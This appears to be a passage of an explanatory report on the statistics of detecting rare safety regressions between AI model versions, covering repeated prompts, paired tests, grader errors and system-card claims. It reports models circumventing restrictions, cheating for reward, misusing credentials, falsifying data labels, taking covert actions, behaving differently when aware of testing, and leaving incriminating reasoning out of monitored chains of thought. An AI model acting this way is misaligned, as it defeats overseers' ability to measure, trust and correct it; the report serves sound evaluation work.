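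The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, which covers the most advanced models, places lighter duties on the developer of a "similarly safe or safer model". The developer doesn't have to arrange independent outside evaluations of that model for the risk in question, or give outside evaluators free access to it after release. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the developer can also be exempt from publishing summaries of safety reports.

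A developer compares the new model with a "safe reference model". To qualify, the new model must not raise materially different risk scenarios or have any known differences that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk. Its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". Higher scores count as riskier because the benchmarks measure capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks.

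These conditions resemble a non-inferiority test, but the Code specifies no numerical margin, confidence level or sample size. The phrase about error could also be read to mean that a difference smaller than the statistical error doesn't count. Under that reading, a smaller benchmark makes qualifying easier, whereas it would make a non-inferiority test harder to pass. With 200 questions and two models that score about 50%, the 95% interval for the difference extends almost 10 points to either side, so a substantially more capable model could appear equal to its predecessor.

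The Code also requires developers to account for measurement error with a "sufficiently wide safety margin", which points toward the stricter reading. A safety margin makes the test harder to pass, unlike a non-inferiority margin, which sets how much worsening is tolerable. A developer could apply both by requiring the upper end of the interval to stay below a stated limit. The developer must justify the comparison in a report to the EU's AI Office, which could ask for this calculation.

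The Code does more to prevent gradual decline. A reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter was published or have completed the full risk assessment, which seems to prevent a chain of exempted models from each relying on the last. The condition about "known differences" is the weak point for rare behaviors, because a developer who has never measured how often a model assists with a particular crime will not know of any difference between versions, and capability benchmarks will not reveal one.

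## How do repeated prompts and grading errors change the number needed?

The sample sizes so far are for tests with independent trials and a grader that makes no mistakes, but real tests often meet neither condition. Ten replies to one prompt usually carry less information than one reply to each of ten prompts. If the grader wrongly flags one acceptable reply in 200, detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% can take five times as many trials.

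### Two models that both fail 1% of the time

Suppose model A has a 1% chance of failing on any prompt, while model B always fails on one prompt in 100 and never fails on the rest. A developer tests each model on 100 prompts, with 10 replies to each prompt.

For model A, repeating a prompt is as informative as using a new one. The 1,000 replies will contain about 10 failures, give or take 3, and the chance of seeing none is about 1 in 23,000. For model B, the other nine replies to a prompt always have the same outcome as the first, so the developer has in effect run only 100 trials. The test has a 37% chance of including no bad prompts, in which case all 1,000 replies will be fine. If the trials in the running example had this structure, the difference between 10 and 20 failures would be the difference between one bad prompt and two.

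Most models fall between A and B. The *intraclass correlation*, $\rho$, measures how strongly replies to the same prompt resemble each other. It is 0 for model A and 1 for model B. If the overall failure rate is $p$ and one reply to a prompt fails, the chance that another reply to that prompt also fails is $p+\rho(1-p)$. For a rare behavior, this is close to $\rho$ unless $\rho$ is also tiny. A developer can therefore estimate $\rho$ by collecting one reply to each prompt and rerunning the prompts whose replies failed.

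### What a repeat is worth

The *design effect* is the factor by which this correlation increases the variance of the estimated rate. With $m$ replies per prompt, it is

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

Dividing the number of replies by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent trials that would give as much information. In an example from Kaur, 10 replies per prompt and a correlation of 0.1 give a design effect of 1.9, so 1,000 replies are equivalent to about 526 independent trials. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% then takes about 4,400 replies per version instead of 2,316.

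However many replies the developer collects to one prompt, they count as at most $1/\rho$ independent trials, or 10 in this example. Running each of AdvBench's 520 prompts 70 times therefore gives an effective sample of only about 4,600. Unlimited repeats would raise it to no more than 5,200, far short of the 37,000 needed to detect a drop from 0.1% to 0.05%.

The effective sample size describes the variance, and Kaur warns that using it in other formulas gives only an approximation. With 100 prompts, 10 replies each and a 1% failure rate, using an effective sample size of 526 gives an estimated 0.5% chance of seeing no failures. A beta-binomial model, which gives each prompt its own failure rate, gives a 0.09% chance for the same correlation. If all the replies were independent, the chance would be 0.004%. Any positive correlation between replies to the same prompt makes a run with no failures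 more likely, so an upper bound on the failure rate calculated from the total number of replies is too low.

Measured correlations between answers to the same prompt vary widely. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which examines when language models name particular people, found a correlation of 0.258, so its 2,400 answers to 120 prompts gave as much information as 407 independent answers. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found correlations between 0.59 and 0.95 on a programming test. At those levels, rerunning one item any number of times gives no more information than 1.7 independent trials.

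Prompts that look different can have the same problem if they share a template. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, contains about 45 questions for each rule, and the correlation within a rule is about 0.9. Adjusting for this correlation cuts the effective sample to about 130 questions and widens the margin of error for a model's accuracy from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. All three studies measured common outcomes, so a developer testing for rare failures needs to estimate the correlation again.

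*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) provides evidence closer to safety testing. Larsen collected 20 replies to each of 876 harmful prompts from four small models, and a grader labeled each reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label. These unstable prompts clustered by subject. For 89% of the 112 copyright-related requests, fewer than 16 of the 20 replies received the same label, while none of the 15 self-harm prompts was that unstable. Failures like these therefore depend on the prompt but can also vary between replies to the same prompt.

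Larsen recommends up to ten replies per prompt to label each prompt correctly. A developer estimating a model's overall failure rate should instead spend the same budget on new prompts when possible. Repeats make sense when good prompts are scarce or expensive to write.

### Four prompts or 1,640 replies?

The model card for Claude 2, which Anthropic released in 2023, shows why it matters whether a test counts prompts or responses. According to Kaur, the card reports that 4 of 328 harmful prompts (1.2%, with an exact 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%) drew a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and Kaur points out that the card does not give the number of harmful responses, which determines a user's risk.

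If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2% per response. Dividing the four flagged prompts by the 1,640 responses gives the lowest of these rates and, if the responses are treated as independent, an upper limit of about 0.6%. But the failures were not independent. Kaur notes that one of the four prompts succeeded in about half of its samples.

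The share of prompts flagged for at least one failure also depends on the number of replies per prompt. A prompt that causes a failure 10% of the time has a 41% chance of being flagged after five replies and a 65% chance after ten. If a developer doubled the number of replies for the next version, the share of flagged prompts would rise even if the model had not changed.

### Running both versions on the same prompts

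When both versions answer the same prompts, the developer can compare them prompt by prompt. *McNemar's test*, from 1947, uses only the prompts where one version passes and the other fails. If nothing has changed, either version is equally likely to be the one that fails, so the p-value comes from the same coin-toss calculation as before.

In the running example, the old version fails on 10 of 1,000 prompts and the new one on 20. The result depends on how many of the original 10 prompts the new version also fails on.

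| Old failures that recur | Only the old version fails | Only the new version fails | Two-sided p | Prompts needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20 | 0.099 | 2,350 |
| Half | 5 | 15 | 0.041 | 1,560 |
| All | 0 | 10 | 0.002 | 790 |

The first two numbers in the last column come from a version of the earlier formula. If $P_0$ is the share of prompts on which only the old version fails and $P_1$ the share on which only the new one does,

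$$n = 7.85\times\frac{P_0+P_1-(P_1-P_0)^2}{(P_1-P_0)^2}$$

The third is an exact calculation, because six disagreements in one direction are then enough for significance.

If failures are scattered at random, as in model A, the new version repeats only about 2% of the old failures. The formula then gives 2,316 prompts, the same as for two separate sets, so pairing doesn't reduce the number needed. Pairing can reduce it greatly, especially for small changes, when failures recur on particular prompts, as in model B. For example, if the new version repeats every old failure, detecting a rise from 1% to 1.2% requires about 3,950 prompts instead of 42,700.

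Such complete overlap is unlikely for rare failures, because each reply also depends partly on chance. A prompt with a 10% failure rate in both versions will rarely fail in both if each version answers once. If every prompt keeps its old failure rate, pairing with one reply per version reduces the number of trials by a fraction equal to the correlation $\rho$, so a correlation of 0.1 reduces it by only 10%.

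Pairing matters more when the developer also uses repeats. Suppose the versions have similar overall rates, and let $r$ be the correlation between their failure rates across prompts. The design effect for the difference is then

$$1+(m-1)\rho-m\rho r$$

With 10 replies per prompt and $\rho=0.1$, the multiplier is 1.9 if the two versions have unrelated weak spots and 0.9 if they have the same ones. *Who Gets Named* also notes that applying the usual design effect to models that answered the same prompts would correct in the wrong direction. It compares models by shuffling the outcomes within each prompt, which correctly accounts for repeats, whereas running McNemar's test on every reply as if it were a separate prompt would not.

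Pairing the two models' results by prompt can't make up for having too few failures. Anthropic's announcement *Claude 2* described the model as "2x better" than Claude 1.3 at giving harmless responses on a large set of harmful prompts. If that meant 4 flagged prompts for Claude 2 and 8 for Claude 1.3, the coin toss would give a p-value of 0.39. Even with pairing, the p-value would be 0.125 if all 4 were also among Claude 1.3's 8.

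### How Amazon researchers detect degraded models

*When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses McNemar's test to check whether a model has lost accuracy after *quantization*, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision so that it takes fewer resources to run. The paper's exact, one-sided version tests only whether the original model scored higher on more than half of the questions where the two scores differ.

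The test used up to 25,282 questions per model. One quantized version of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, scored 0.29 percentage points below the original, with a paired p-value of 0.025. Treating the two runs as independent would give a p-value of about 0.28. The two versions' results differed on only 4.2% of the questions, so most of the noise in their scores canceled in the paired comparison.

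The evidence for that 0.29-point loss is modest, though it is clear for larger losses. Kübler and colleagues calculate p-values in three ways: pooling all the tasks, looking for the largest drop on a single task, and combining the p-values from separate tasks. They report a degradation if any of the three is below 0.05, which could in principle raise the false-alarm rate to 15%. For the 0.29-point loss, the other two p-values were 0.046 and 0.076.

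In the control runs, rerunning the same model, or running it on different software or hardware, changed the score on 1.3% to 2.8% of the questions, although none of these reruns showed a significant loss. A developer who sees a few new failures in a safety test therefore can't assume that the new version caused them. The developer needs to check whether new failures clearly outnumber new passes.

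This work applies poorly to rare failures for two reasons. First, a quantized model is a near copy of the original, while a retrained version may have quite different weaknesses. Second, the models' accuracy was mostly between 30% and 60%, a range in which two independent runs would disagree on about half the questions. When failures are rare, the versions agree on nearly every prompt anyway, so pairing has less noise to remove.

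Kübler and colleagues also suggest dropping questions whose scores are unlikely to change. They ran the original model 10 times on a set of 12,032 questions and found 5,604 whose score never varied. Removing those nearly halved the set and kept 86% to 89% of the later disagreements. This would be a mistake for rare failures. If every prompt has a 1% failure rate, about 90% of prompts will show no failure in 10 runs, so the developer would discard most of the prompts where a regression could appear.

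### What a few false positives do

A grader can miss failures or flag acceptable replies. Its *sensitivity*, $s$, is the share of true failures that it flags. Its *false-positive rate*, $f$, is the share of acceptable replies that it flags by mistake. If the true failure rate is $p$, the flags consist of a share $s$ of the failures and a share $f$ of everything else:

$$\text{observed rate} = s\,p+f\,(1-p)$$

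Suppose the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%, and the true failure rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%. Among 100,000 replies from the old version, the grader flags 90 of the 100 failures and about 500 acceptable replies, 590 in all. Among 100,000 from the new version, it flags 180 of the 200 failures and 499 acceptable replies, 679 in all, so the observed rate rises by only 15%.

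The next table shows how many trials per version it takes to detect that doubling with different graders.

| Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Apparent rise | Trials per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 100% | 23,500 |
| 90% | 0 | 100% | 26,100 |
| 90% | 0.05% | 64% | 35,800 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 15% | 123,500 |

False positives cause nearly all of the increase in trials needed. Missing a tenth of the failures raises the number needed by about a tenth, because the ratio between the versions' failure rates stays the same and there are fewer failures to count. False positives add noise that makes the change harder to detect, and the problem worsens as the behavior gets rarer. With the grader in the last row, detecting a doubling from one in 100,000 would take about 980 million trials per version instead of 2.35 million.

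Running the same grader several times on each reply does little to fix this. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings from the same model gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings on one test set. The model tended to repeat its mistakes on the same items, so the design effect was large here too.

### Correcting the observed rate

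A developer who knows the two error rates can solve the equation for the true rate:

$$p = \frac{\text{observed rate}-f}{s-f}$$

This is the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, a 1978 method from medical screening. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model graders. In the example, the correction converts the observed rates of 0.59% and 0.68% back to 0.1% and 0.2%.

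Correcting the observed rates for grading errors recovers the size of the change but doesn't reduce the number of trials needed. The correction subtracts the same amount from both rates and divides both results by the same number, so the difference and its standard error grow by the same factor, and the test is no more likely to detect the change.

The developer must estimate $s$ and $f$ from replies that people have also labeled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in these estimates, and a method for dividing the human labels between acceptable replies and failures. When failures are rare, error in the estimated false-positive rate matters most. For a true rate of 0.1%, the paper's variance formula puts the best division at more than 200 labels on acceptable replies for each label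 on a failure.

Even then, the number of labels needed can be impractical. If people label 1,000 acceptable replies and the grader's false-positive rate is 0.5%, the standard error of the estimated rate is 0.22 percentage points, twice the failure rate the developer wants to measure. Reducing it to 0.02 points would take about 124,000 labels.

With too few labels, the corrected rate can be negative. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether titles that language models recommended existed in a catalog. For one catalog, the estimate of the grader's specificity (one minus the false-positive rate) was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative corrected rates to zero. Its grader correctly classified 91 of 94 negative examples, which implies a false-positive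 rate of 3.2%. Any observed rate below 3.2% therefore becomes a corrected rate of zero. For a rare behavior, this rule could set both versions' rates to zero and hide any change between them.

If the grader errs equally on both versions, a poor estimate of $f$ affects the difference much less than the ratio. Suppose the developer estimates the false-positive rate at 0.4% when it is really 0.5%. The corrected rates become 0.21% and 0.31%. The difference is still 0.1 percentage points, but the ratio falls from 2 to about 1.5.

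### Human review of flagged replies

For rare behaviors, it is usually better to have people check every flagged reply and discard the false positives. If the reviewers make no errors, the measurement has 90% sensitivity and no false positives, so it needs 26,100 trials per version instead of 123,500. Reading about 330 flagged replies across both versions would therefore avoid nearly 200,000 trials.

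The reviewers should not see the grader's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed it on the labeling form and acknowledges that this makes people more likely to agree with it. Mixing in some unflagged replies keeps reviewers from guessing the verdict, and hiding which version wrote each reply removes another source of bias.

Reviewing only the replies a grader flags won't uncover the failures it missed. The ratio between the two versions' failure rates will still be accurate if the grader misses the same share of failures in both. But if it catches 90% of the old version's failures and only 45% of the new version's, a true doubling from 0.1% to 0.2% will look like no change, because reviewers will confirm failures in 0.09% of replies for both versions.

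A random check of unflagged replies would probably not reveal this. In the old version, about one unflagged reply in 10,000 is a missed failure, so a reviewer who reads 1,000 of them has a 90% chance of finding none. A test as large as OpenAI's traffic study, with hundreds of thousands of replies, would contain dozens of missed failures, but nobody could read all the unflagged replies. A second grader with a looser rule can pick out the most suspicious replies for review, although it may miss some of the same failures as the first.

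### When the grader errs differently on the two versions

A new version may write longer replies, add more warnings or refuse in a different tone. If the grader makes more mistakes on the new style, the observed rate can change while the true rate stays the same. Suppose both versions fail in 0.1% of trials, but the grader's false-positive rate is 0.5% on the old version and 0.7% on the new one. The observed rate rises from 0.59% to 0.79%. With 23,500 trials per version, the developer would find a statistically significant change about three times in four, and more trials would make this false finding more likely.

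The Rogan–Gladen correction makes this worse if the developer estimates the grader's error rates on the old version and reuses them for the new one. The corrected rate would appear to rise from 0.1% to 0.32%. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid for a different set of replies if the grader's errors depend only on whether a reply is truly good or bad. That may not hold for two models with different styles.

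Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case where correcting two models' scores with the same grader error rates failed badly. Two language models graded exam answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. One grader's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points lower, and the correction with shared error rates put it 33 points lower, with an interval that excluded zero. The other grader produced the same reversal. Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed the false certainty, but the first grader's interval then ran from −64 to +53 points.

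Another estimator, PPI++, did better. It makes an estimate from each model's human-labeled replies and uses the grader's verdicts only to adjust it. In biology, it got the direction of the difference right but overstated the size, at about 14 points. It is weak for rare failures because a random sample of 1,000 human-labeled replies will often contain one failure or none.

Fiedler recommends checking *Youden's J* (sensitivity minus the false-positive rate) for each model and reporting the difference with an interval. A large difference is a clear warning, but a small one provides only weak reassurance: in mathematics, the intervals for that difference included zero, yet the shared correction still produced a confident difference of 6 to 9 points between models that were practically equal. J is also a poor guide to rare behaviors. The grader with 90% sensitivity and 0.5% false positives has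 a J of 0.895, far above any in Fiedler's study, yet about 85% of its flags on the old version are wrong.

Graders do not always favor one model's style. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* used a grader from the same company as one of the four models it assessed, and the grader's net error was almost identical for that model (−4.1 percentage points) and the others (−3.9). This suggests the grader had no large bias, but even a small bias matters when a behavior is rare. If the behavior's rate is 0.1%, a rise in the false-positive rate from 0.5% to 0.59% produces as many extra flags as a true doubling of the behavior. A study would need a very large number of labels to rule out a rise that small.

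Changing the grader's instructions between versions creates the same problem. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave four graders safety policies that meant the same thing in different words. Beyond the graders' normal variation, rewording changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, and 18% to 43% of the changed verdicts were on clear-cut cases. Their main sample deliberately included many ambiguous cases, so the rate would probably be lower on ordinary replies. A larger grader, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no changes beyond its normal variation. Switching graders can also affect the results, since the two that Larsen compared agreed on only 89% of replies.

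The developer should therefore grade both versions with the same model and the same instructions, and have people check the outputs it flags from both. To check for missed failures, the developer can take known failures, rewrite them in each version's style and measure what share the grader catches. With 200 examples per style, a drop from 90% to 45% would be easy to detect, but a drop from 90% to 85% would usually go undetected.

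## Do published system cards support their claims about rare behaviors?

Developers usually publish a *system card* with each new model, reporting how it performed in safety tests. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one harm rate given with an exact numerator and denominator. This was presumably the 4 of 328 prompts in the Claude 2 card, which was among the nine. None of the documents gave the correlation between trials.

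Readers can still check some claims without the counts, because error bars and even rounding indicate how large a test was. The cards that Anthropic and OpenAI published in September 2026 report a regression, several findings of no difference, a row of zeros and a few very large improvements.

### "Somewhat more often"

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them acknowledges that the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests "somewhat more often" than recent Claude models. The test covered 16 policy areas in seven languages. Anthropic ran it through the API, the interface that other companies' software uses, and on the Claude.ai website, where a *system prompt* (standing instructions placed before the user's message) adds safety guidance. The table converts the published harmless rates into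 failure rates.

| Model | API, no system prompt | Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% ± 0.73 | 0.47% ± 0.08 |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% ± 0.16 | 1.46% ± 0.14 |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% ± 0.15 | 0.80% ± 0.07 |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% ± 0.21 | 0.46% ± 0.07 |
| Mythos 5 | 2.91% ± 0.20 | not offered |

The captions do not define the ± figures, but the figures are probably 95% intervals. On the card's child-safety test, Fable 5.1 has a failure rate of 0.10% ± 0.15. The standard error of a failure rate can't be larger than the rate itself, since even a single failure in $n$ trials gives a rate of $1/n$ and a standard error of about $1/n$. The ± must therefore be wider than one standard error.

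On that reading, the regression is real. Through the API, Fable 5.1's failure rate is 1.67 percentage points above Opus 5's (interval 0.9 to 2.4). The rate is 46% higher than Opus 5's (rate ratio 1.46, interval 1.26 to 1.68) and 83% higher than Mythos 5's (1.83, 1.57 to 2.13), which is more than "somewhat" suggests.

Fable 5.1's error bar is more than four times as wide as Opus 5's. If the trials were independent, these widths would correspond to about 3,600 responses for Fable 5.1 and 53,000 for Opus 5. Either Anthropic tested the new model far less or it calculated the bars differently. The tables don't include prompt counts, so readers can't tell which.

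The average also doesn't show where the model got worse. Anthropic attributes most of the gap with Opus 5 to questions about illegal drugs. If the 16 policy areas had equal numbers of prompts, the failure rate in that area would have risen by at least 13 points. In one case, the model declined to name a dose for injection and then described how to inject more safely. The grading is deliberately conservative, so it counted many responses as failures even though they discouraged drug use. Some readers would regard part of this regression as acceptable harm reduction.

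On Claude.ai, the comparison with Opus 5 reverses, and Fable 5.1 fails about a third as often. Its failure rate is 1.02 times that of Fable 5, the model it replaced there, with an interval from 0.81 to 1.28. Anthropic did not set a non-inferiority limit in advance, but this interval would have just met a limit of 1.3. The new model is therefore about as safe as before for people using the website, but worse on this test for companies that build on the API without a system prompt.

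### "Within the margin of error"

The same card reports results from longer conversations in which a simulated user tries to draw the model into helping with child abuse. Through the API, Fable 5.1 behaved inappropriately in 16% (± 6) of them, compared with 11% (± 5) for Mythos 5. Anthropic correctly describes the results as within the margin of error of recent models, but the interval for the change runs from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 13, so the failure rate could have more than doubled.

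The error bars imply only about 150 conversations per model. A test of that size would detect a true rise from 11% to 16% about a quarter of the time, and reaching 80% power would require about 730 conversations each. Fable 5.1 had the highest failure rate of the five models in the table, but the difference is still inconclusive when the four older models are pooled. Their combined rate is about 12%, and the interval for the difference runs from −3 to +10 points.

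Cards often use similar wording. In the Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic calls that model's overall safety performance "comparable" to Sonnet 4.6's. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that a regression on hateful requests containing images is not statistically significant. Both descriptions are reasonable, but neither gives an upper bound on how much performance may have worsened.

### 4,100 audit sessions

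Anthropic also runs an automated audit in which one model acts as an investigator and puts the tested model in awkward situations. Another model then scores each session on several dozen scales, each with a maximum of 10. Each tested model went through about 4,100 sessions, based on about 2,100 scenarios. Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behavior and better than Mythos 5, and the charts show 95% intervals.

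These results are average scores, so a reader can't convert them into failure rates. The average would rise by 0.09 whether one session in 100 became nine points worse or nine sessions in 100 each became one point worse. For a rare and severe behavior, the difference between those two cases matters most.

Even with failure counts, the audit would be too small to detect changes in the rarest behaviors. With 4,100 independent sessions per model, it could detect a doubling with 80% power only if the base rate were at least about 0.6%. If the two sessions on a scenario always had the same outcome, that minimum would rise to about 1.1%. Anthropic writes that some behaviors are too rare for any feasible number of investigations to characterize well.

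Monitoring of Anthropic's internal traffic found Fable 5.1 circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions, and Anthropic says this rate is "probably" lower than Mythos 5's. The hedge is appropriate, because detecting whether a 0.01% rate has halved takes about 471,000 independent completions per version. The system card doesn't give the number of completions or flags behind this comparison, so readers can't calculate an uncertainty interval for the change or even confirm its direction.

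Another comparison uses training episodes, which are far more plentiful. Mythos 5.1 obtained a reward by cheating in about 0.06% of episodes on a large family of coding tasks, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. Anthropic calls the new rate "significantly below all of them". Detecting a fall from 0.12% to 0.06% requires about 39,000 episodes per model, and the measurement plausibly included that many because it sampled every step of training. The bigger uncertainty is that the models trained on different mixtures of tasks.

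The measured rate of credential misuse can depend heavily on the mixture of tasks. On a fixed set of tasks that the earliest models had also trained on, the classifier never flagged Mythos 5.1, and it flagged every other model in less than 0.01% of episodes. On Mythos 5.1's full training mixture, which includes newer tasks, it flagged 0.43% of episodes. Using the same tasks for every model makes the comparison fair but leaves out newer situations where the behavior may appear.

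### Zeros without denominators

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which is on by default for users and tells the model when to ask for their approval. Several of Astra's rates are 0.0%.

| Unwanted outcome | Without policy, Sol → Astra | With policy, Sol → Astra |
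|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% → 3.4% | 8.0% → 3.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% → 0.0% | 1.0% → 0.3% |
| Circumventing restrictions | 0.4% → 0.0% | 0.2% → 0.0% |

The overall improvement is convincing under almost any assumption about the size of the test. With the policy, the fall from 8.0% to 3.0% is statistically significant at about 160 tasks per model. Sol's rate of 0.2% in the last row requires at least 400 tasks in that category, because one failure in fewer tasks would round to a higher rate.

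The zeros are harder to judge because OpenAI does not give the number of tasks with the rates. Fisher's test requires at least six failures against none for a significant difference. At the reported rates, that would take about 210 tasks per model for destructive actions without the policy. For circumventing restrictions, it would take about 1,500 without the policy and 3,000 with it. If the test had 500 tasks, Sol's 0.2% would be a single failure, and the change to 0.0% would be no evidence of improvement. Without the number of tasks, readers also cannot calculate an upper bound on Astra's failure rate.

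Service disruption shows why a zero should be reported with that bound. Astra's rate was 0.0% without the policy and 0.3% with it. The policy's instructions to be more careful are unlikely to have caused disruptions, so it is more likely that a rare behavior appeared by chance in one run and not in the other.

OpenAI also writes that showing Astra the policy further reduced its rate of unwanted outcomes, from 3.4% to 3.0%. If the two conditions used separate sets of tasks, a difference this small would be statistically significant only with about 15,000 tasks per condition. If they used the same tasks and every failure with the policy was also a failure without it, 1,500 would be enough. Without the task counts or how many failures the two conditions shared, the claim remains unsupported.

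On September 9, six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added to its alignment section that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

### 34 flags against 73

On its most important comparison, the Astra card does better than the documents in Kaur's review. OpenAI had Astra and Sol each produce the final turn in the same 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, and an automated monitor rated the severity of any misaligned behavior. At severity 3 or higher, which includes deleting cloud data without asking, the monitor flagged Astra 34 times (63 per 100,000 tasks) and Sol 73 times (135 per 100,000).

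OpenAI summarizes this as roughly half as many flags, and the counts support that summary. The conditional binomial test gives a p-value of about 0.0002, and the 95% interval for the reduction is 30% to 69%. The evidence would be stronger if any tasks were flagged for both models. Tasks from the same project might be correlated, which would increase the variance, but the result would stay significant unless the variance were nearly four times as large.

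Half as many flags means half as much misbehavior only if the monitor catches the same share of each model's misbehavior. OpenAI judged misalignment from the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before acting. The same card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's severe actions and 42% of Astra's, the true rates would be equal.

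A drop in sensitivity that large seems unlikely to explain the whole result. According to OpenAI, many highly destructive actions are incriminating enough to flag without any reasoning. A smaller drop is quite possible, and would mean the true improvement was less than 53%. Although the total fell, flags for credential searching became more frequent.

### Changes too large to miss

Some improvements are so large that sampling error hardly matters. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, tested models on a simulated research task about AI welfare. OpenAI reports that the older model, Sol, falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs, and Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. The 95% intervals are 27% to 46% for Sol and 0.11% to 0.27% for Astra. A hundred runs of Sol were enough to show the drop because 36 of them were failures.

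*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) reported a similarly clear change in an earlier experiment, which trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against deception. The rate of *covert actions*, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. To detect a change of that size, the sample-size formula requires about 58 independent trials per version, so a single run in each environment would have been more than enough.

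Schoen and colleagues doubted the interpretation for a different reason. In its reasoning, the model often mentioned that it was being tested. Their experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert actions, so they could not rule out that it caused part of the fall.

Apollo has the same concern about Astra, whose reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the effort setting. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior in its tests are not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. A rough calculation suggests that the awareness Astra expressed can't fully explain the fall in falsified labels. If that awareness had suppressed every falsification in half the runs, the rate in the other half would be about 0.34%, still a hundredth of Sol's. But a model may also recognize a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

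Awareness of being tested is a bigger problem when measuring small changes, because it differs between versions. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's audits, internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice appeared in 35% of sessions with Mythos 5.1 and 43% with Mythos 5.2. Suppose a behavior occurs in 1% of the sessions where the model does not react to the test and in none where it does. The measured rate would then fall from 0.65% to 0.57%, an apparent improvement of 12%, even though the model's behavior outside tests had not changed. Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the real effect of this awareness, cheema argues, so readers don't know how far to adjust the results.

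### What hard prompts gain and what they cost

Most of these tests use situations designed to provoke failures. OpenAI introduced its current set of challenging prompts because recent models passed nearly everything in the earlier set, which left little room to measure progress. Anthropic says it grades strictly for a similar reason, to expose a wider range of possible failures, and that its audit scores are useful mainly for comparing models.

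If hard prompts raise a behavior's rate from one in 100,000 to 1%, detecting a doubling takes about a thousandth as many trials. No developer could compare versions on dozens of rare behaviors before each release without some way to make failures more frequent in testing.

A change measured on hard prompts may not match the change users see, and OpenAI's own production figures often differed from its test results in size and sometimes in direction. Small details of a test can also change the rate more than a new model version does. When the UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges, the model attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs. After the institute made the ban on internet access more explicit, Astra did so in 2 of 500.

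Kaur compared the prompts in two public safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Kaur adds that this shows only that the benchmarks differ from ordinary use. The prompts might be much closer to what real attackers write, but no large public collection of such attacks exists to test that.

Hard prompts can also favor the new version if they were chosen because earlier models failed on them. OpenAI draws both its challenging prompts and its test for factual errors from past failures. The factual-error test uses conversations in which users had flagged mistakes by earlier models. OpenAI also says it expects older models to score lower on its fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), because attackers designed those prompts to defeat the older models.

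Suppose two versions of a model each fail consistently on 1% of all prompts, and half of the prompts each version fails on also make the other fail. On a test made up of the old version's failures, the old version would fail every time and the new one half the time, even though their overall failure rates are the same. Keeping some attackers' prompts out of training, as OpenAI did for half of its jailbreak prompts, prevents the new model from learning those attackers' methods but does not remove this bias. A fairer test would include prompts found by searching equally hard for failures in both versions.

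## Can real user conversations reveal the change?

Deliberately hard prompts make failures frequent enough to count, but the measured change can be larger than the change in ordinary use, or in the opposite direction. OpenAI has tested an alternative called *deployment simulation*, in which the developer takes ordinary past conversations with the old version, has the new version write the next reply, and counts the failures. Williams and colleagues compared forecasts made this way with ChatGPT's behavior after each release.

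### How the simulation works

The procedure has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old version, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new version write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the grader's instructions and measure how often each behavior occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
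5. After the release, grade real replies from the new version in the same way and compare the rates.

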